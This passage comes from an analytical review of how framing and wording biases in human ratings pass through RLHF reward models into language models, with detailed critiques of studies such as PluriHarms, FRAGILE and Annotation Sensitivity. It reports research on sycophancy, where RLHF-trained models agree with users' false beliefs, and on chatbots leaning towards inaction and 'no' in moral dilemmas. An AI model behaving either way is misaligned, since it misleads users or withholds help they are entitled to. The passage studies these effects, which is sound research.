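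In 2026, several papers extended this analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, usually of the Bradley-Terry form, first learns from people's comparisons how to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A bias in the comparisons therefore passes through both the reward model's training and the language model's.

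Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a small bias from the labels to the trained model. If 20% of labels come from annotators in an altered state that moves their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall share moves by 3 points. If two answers would otherwise be equally popular, that change from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the difference in their scores. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The odds rise by 13% when λ = 1 and more than triple when λ = 0.1.

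Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a bias that resembles a wording effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. If annotators favour agreement, an answer's score depends partly on what the user happened to say. For each question, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' preferences, the sign of this average determines whether the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and so whether light training makes the language model more sycophantic. The reward model can avoid this bias even if annotators prefer the correcting answer in only a few pairs, as long as their preference in those pairs is strong enough.

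To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

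Balancing the data between the two sides of a debate doesn't remove this bias. Annotators could favour agreement with users on both sides, so the direction of the bias depends on how each question is worded. All the presentations share this bias, just as they share the shrinking gap between Push and Switch.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. To apply it, developers need to detect agreement reliably and to know which beliefs are false. They can look up the answers to factual questions, but for moral questions they would need to know which of the user's moral views are mistaken, which is the kind of knowledge a value learner is supposed to provide.

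*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. It divides the learned reward into a part that tracks what people would really accept and a spurious part, and shows that training favours answers that score well on either. In a simple example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed to predict acceptance well. A presentation effect could contribute to the spurious part. If annotators give new verdicts under the same frame, a reward model can therefore predict them accurately and still be a poor target for training.

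### Corrections that use outside information

A learner can't detect a shift shared by all the verdicts from those verdicts alone, so any correction needs outside information or assumptions. For a survey with a single frame, b could be borrowed from published experiments. McDonald and colleagues' average framing effect of d = 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds between the frames, which makes b about 0.45. Subtracting this from the philosophers' "die" estimate gives 0.87, still three times the midpoint of 0.29. The true effects also vary between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in d, which adds a margin of error of about ±0.57 that collecting more verdicts can't reduce. If publication bias has inflated the average, a borrowed b may also overcorrect in other cases.

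A more cautious learner can report a range. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats annotators as possibly biased relative to an ideal judge whom nobody observes. Rather than assuming independent label noise, it trains the model to do as well as it can under the worst of a set of possible judges. For the disease problem, a designer might allow a push of up to 1.04 in either direction. "Die" verdicts would then fit values from 0.29 to 2.36, and "saved" verdicts would fit values from −1.79 to 0.29. If one of the frames might be neutral, the other could be responsible for the full 2.08, and the "die" range would extend down to −0.75. The learner could then no longer determine which programme people prefer. This uncertainty is justified, but the designer still has to choose how large a push to allow.

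Checking individual annotators can identify unreliable ones but can miss a bias they all share. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to encourage careful work, and one of its models gives each annotator a separate reliability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Golden questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the rest, can expose carelessness. But a careful annotator who shares everybody's framing bias would pass unless the golden questions vary the frame. Developers could also use repeated questions like those in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) to filter out annotators whose answers change with the wording, but this would not remove a bias that affects the remaining annotators equally.

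Knowing more about where the neutral point lies would help more. Researchers could add a third version of the disease problem that states both how many people each programme saves and how many die, as Anton Kühberger did for the certain option. If about 57% of philosophers chose the gamble in that version, this would support the estimate of 0.29 and the assumption that the two frames push equally in opposite directions. If only 32% did, the "saved" frame would appear to be neutral, and the learner should infer −0.75. This test assumes that a fuller description is fairer, which seems much easier to defend than the assumption that two opposite biases are the same size.

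## Evidence from annotation data and language models

To estimate a presentation term, a designer needs verdicts on more than one version of the same case. Surveys can supply these, but the human ratings that developers use to train language models seldom do. This makes it hard to tell whether those ratings contain presentation effects and whether the trained models pick them up.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these ratings train the reward model that guides the language model's training. A rating of whether a request is harmful, or whether an answer to it is appropriate, is close to a moral judgment, so order, framing and wording may affect it in the same way.

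### Contradictory ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) looked for contradictions in two data sets that contain enough similar items to compare. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI, on a scale from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children).

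Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent. Their appendix gives 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on many more pairs. But many of the similar items differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one PluriHarms pair, for example, one item asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked the same about teenagers.

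Ghafouri and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The text hadn't changed, so these cases look like random error or inattention, not a wording effect. Only four of the 44 concerned ethical or political content.

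In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in everything but wording.

| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting a reactor's power while defeating its safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
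| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average moved by only about one point because the changes cancelled out. The change of wording would therefore have little effect on a learner that averaged these ratings. Only the reactor pair shows a shift in a common direction. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the data don't show how much the ratings would have varied without any change of wording.

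The pairs may not be equivalent either. A single researcher judged them equivalent, and the two Goldman Sachs questions are about different people. Li and colleagues also had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful. Their final selection could include two versions of the same original, so two similar requests may differ in harmfulness by design.

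### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues base their claim that the inconsistency is "directionally biased" on a different measure. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. This inconsistency ratio is far below 1 if the person rates requests within a theme much alike, and near 1 if the ratings vary as much within the theme as across all requests.

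People with ratios below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. The correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that more inconsistent people tend to judge more permissively, so the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise.

However, the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose a theme contains five requests that range from nearly harmless to appalling. Someone who rates them all at 90 has a ratio of 0. Someone who rates them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may have a ratio near 1, although these ratings could well be more accurate. The first person's average is 90 and the second's is 60, so the correlation with harshness can arise even if neither person would change an answer. The correlation also reflects differences between people, whereas a presentation effect is a difference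 between versions of a question.

The paper's best-known result depends on the same ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five people at random, either from all annotators or only from those with low ratios, and compared the majority votes, using a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Because people with low ratios give higher ratings, some majorities would change even if the excluded ratings contained no errors. Many verdicts were also close, since Li and colleagues aimed to place 64% of the requests at the three middle levels of harm.

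The published figure is uncertain. According to the appendix, the majority changed on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%) when only people with low ratios voted, and on 11 when only people with high ratios did. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the effects of removing inconsistent people and removing consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

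PRISM's repeated items can therefore isolate random error, and the reactor pair can perhaps isolate one wording effect. No pair describes the same outcomes as gains and as losses, so the data can't isolate a framing effect. The analyses also don't test for an order effect, which would require comparing ratings of the same request after different preceding requests. Everyone in PluriHarms answered the same question on the same scale, so any bias from the question couldn't be detected.

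Better data need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Giving different annotators different wordings of the same item would require no extra ratings, only writing a second version.

### Models compared with people

If language models only absorbed presentation effects from people, their judgments should shift in the same cases as people's and in no others. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by giving people and models the same dilemmas. The journalist Eric Dolan describes the experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025).

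The first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people from a representative American sample. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

A preference for inaction can look like a preference for the word "no". To separate them, the second study reworded the dilemmas so that "no" sometimes meant acting. For example, "no" to "Should I report my employer?" means staying silent, while "no" to "Should I stay silent?" means reporting. Both versions have the same facts and options. The published study had 474 human participants (490 in an earlier preprint). In the preprint, Cheung and colleagues reported that every model except GPT-4o leaned towards "no". People didn't show this bias, although wording influenced their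 answers somewhat. The models' biases towards inaction and "no" both appeared again in a third study, which used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

Rewording the question reveals the lean towards "no" without any assumption about which act is right, because a consistent judge would switch between "yes" and "no" to keep choosing the same act. The preference for inaction is the same in both wordings, so rewording can't show whether it is a bias or a value the model learned in training. The comparison with people shows only that the model's preference is stronger than theirs.

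A final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text, or in Centaur, a version trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. The biases therefore seem to have come from the training that turned the model into a chatbot, which suggests that a model's bias need not come from human verdicts on the cases it judges.

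The bias towards "no" might still come from human verdicts, in the form of ratings of chatbots' replies. Raters may prefer cautious replies, which could teach a model to say "no" even though the same people wouldn't lean towards "no" when judging a dilemma themselves. Training a chatbot involves several steps, and the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible. Maier told Dolan that ratings of how good answers seem are not enough to detect such biases, and recommended using methods from cognitive psychology to test models for inconsistency.

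The same kind of training can also strengthen a human pattern. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful. The models showed the same tendency, particularly after fine-tuning. This suggests that a model can share some human biases while having others that people lack. The Knobe effect is not a presentation effect, however, because the harmful and helpful cases differ in their facts.

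### The order of the options

Swapping the order of a dilemma's two options leaves every moral fact intact. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested the effect of this swap on Llama 2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, using 50,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars modelled on the Moral Machine. The model's choices changed markedly when they swapped the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". When they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

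More capable models are steadier but still affected by the order of the options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated different principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and came in six levels of severity. For each model and level, the researchers tried to derive a ranking of the principles from the answers. Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels. The researchers turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, which may have made them less consistent than in normal use.

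Averaging hid most of this variation. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers across severity levels and orders, four of the five models produced coherent and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the pooled ranking matched none of the separate rankings. A coherent average therefore doesn't show that a model has a stable view.

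Swapping two options within a question also differs from the order manipulation in the trolley experiments, which changes the earlier *case*. Researchers usually start a fresh conversation for each dilemma, so no earlier case can influence the answer. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of whether models recommend honesty, acknowledges that models judged its dilemmas in isolation and that a sequence might shift the answers. To test whether models share the human asymmetry, researchers would have to present Switch and Push in both orders within one conversation. Famous cases are also harder to test, because a prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem" may trigger a default answer from training. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) notes this problem and includes a variant that describes the scenario in full.

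### Retelling the same dilemma

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" in 11 ways. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault, with five possible verdicts. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because 4 to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changing the viewpoint changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range.

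Two people checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, so the moral facts seem to have stayed the same. But the rewrites changed more than the viewpoint. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two "viewpoint" versions kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended by asking "Am I at fault?" The other retold the story in the third person. The 24.3% figure pools both versions, so part of it may reflect the different question or the loss of the Reddit setting.

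Six other edits added a sentence meant to influence the verdict. Some of these sentences gave the model new evidence. If the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, for example, the model may be right to assign more blame. Others, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", added only the narrator's opinion, yet such self-justification often increased the blame.

Changing the instructions had the largest effect. On a sample of 1,200 texts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions to a separate system message. The verdicts under these two arrangements agreed only 67.6% of the time on the same dilemmas. This figure is hard to compare with the 24.3% because the sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict and so probably contained more ambiguous cases than the full set. Still, the result resembles Landy and colleagues'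 finding that changing the task can change people's answers more than changing the description.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Framing Matters*. They built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas, and reworded each to favour the option the model had originally rejected. One kind of rewording stressed a value that supported that option, another described its consequences as immediate and the other option's as distant, and a third described the favoured option more vividly. As a baseline, they measured how often a neutral paraphrase changed the answer. The table shows the results for the moral dilemmas, with the baseline in brackets.

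| Rewording | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses a different value | 38.0% (14.3%) | 33.4% (12.4%) | 42.6% (13.1%) |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 11.5% (15.5%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 26.1% (13.3%) |
| More vivid description | 12.9% (12.7%) | 9.6% (8.8%) | 12.5% (9.2%) |

Only the first kind of rewording clearly exceeded the baseline in all three models, and it is also the least likely to have preserved the moral facts. In Hwang and colleagues' example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". The last version omits the fact that the post is harmful. An automated check rated the rewordings highly for preserving facts, but a model that changes its answer in this example may be responding to a difference in the facts described. The timing of consequences can also be morally relevant.

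Good judges should respond to changed facts, so a shift in verdict is not always an error. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others. Replacing strangers with the agent's family made most models more willing to break the rule, but it also changed who would benefit. Describing the suffering vividly and spelling out the benefit are closer to presentation effects. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, all three variations pushed verdicts in the same direction as in the models. People responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to an explicit benefit (8 points), whereas most models responded most to the explicit benefit.

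### Attempts to make models more consistent

Training can make a model more consistent under one change of presentation without making it more consistent under others. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), of Google DeepMind, trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair in both orders. It earned a higher reward for the answers it preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

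The researchers rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself, but the model's moral choices became more consistent. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas outside the training data, swapping the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. On 1,391 posts asking for advice, however, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The share also rose when a larger model scored the same replies. When the researchers presented conflicts from each side in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%). Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

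Swapping the options keeps the facts constant, whereas measuring whether the model accepts a user's framing tests whether it goes along with the assumptions in a single account. The second measure therefore doesn't show whether the verdict would change if someone described the same facts differently. The model also became less consistent when judging which of two arguments was better. Its preference depended on their order in about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

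When Hwang and colleagues tried to reduce framing sensitivity by simply instructing the models to be objective, the share of changed decisions across all their dilemmas rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. Two unrelated answers to a question with two equally likely options would differ half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general instead of making them more sensitive to framing.

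Their own method, VALIGN, prompts the model to rely on its core values and alters its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without retraining it. It adds a direction derived from the model's description of its own values and removes directions that respond strongly to vividness and timing. The share of changed decisions fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. Fewer changes are an improvement only if the model still responds to facts. A model that always chose the same option would score 0%, and some of the changes VALIGN prevented may have been reasonable responses to rewordings that altered the case.

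### What would show inheritance

None of these experiments shows that a model acquired a presentation effect from the people who supplied its training data. A model and its annotators may shift in the same direction for different reasons, and the lean towards "no" shows that a model can shift where people don't. Researchers can test directly whether models acquire these effects from people by training copies of the same model on verdicts people gave under different presentations.

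In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned people to versions of the task that differed in layout and order, with all tweets drawn from the same set of 3,000. People called 51.6% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 59.0% when they first judged up to 50 tweets for offensiveness and then went through them again for hate speech. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across versions. Both gaps are about 0.3 in log-odds.

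The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, on each group's labels. The copies made different predictions about new tweets, but they agreed with one another more than the labels had. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the groups' majority labels for hate speech was 0.48 to 0.60, while agreement between the models' predictions was 0.75 to 0.84. Training had apparently averaged out much of the random error.

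The remaining differences could be inherited effects of the task design or random error that training had not removed. If each copy had learned the effect of its own group's task design, it should have been best at predicting new labels from that group, but Kern and colleagues found no such advantage. Training two control copies on labels from different people who did the task in the same way would help to settle the question. Only differences larger than those between the control copies would be evidence of inheritance.

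The same design would work for the disease problem. Researchers could train one copy of a model on verdicts from people who read the "saved" version and another on verdicts from those who read the "die" version. Both copies would then judge a new version that states how many people live and how many die. If the copies fully reproduced the philosophers' framing effect, the first would choose the gamble about 32% of the time and the second about 79%.

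A third copy, trained on both versions, would test whether a model can inherit the framing effect itself. Because a language model's input includes the wording of each question, this copy could learn to choose the gamble when the text mentions deaths and the safe option when it mentions survivors. It would then predict people's answers well in both frames.
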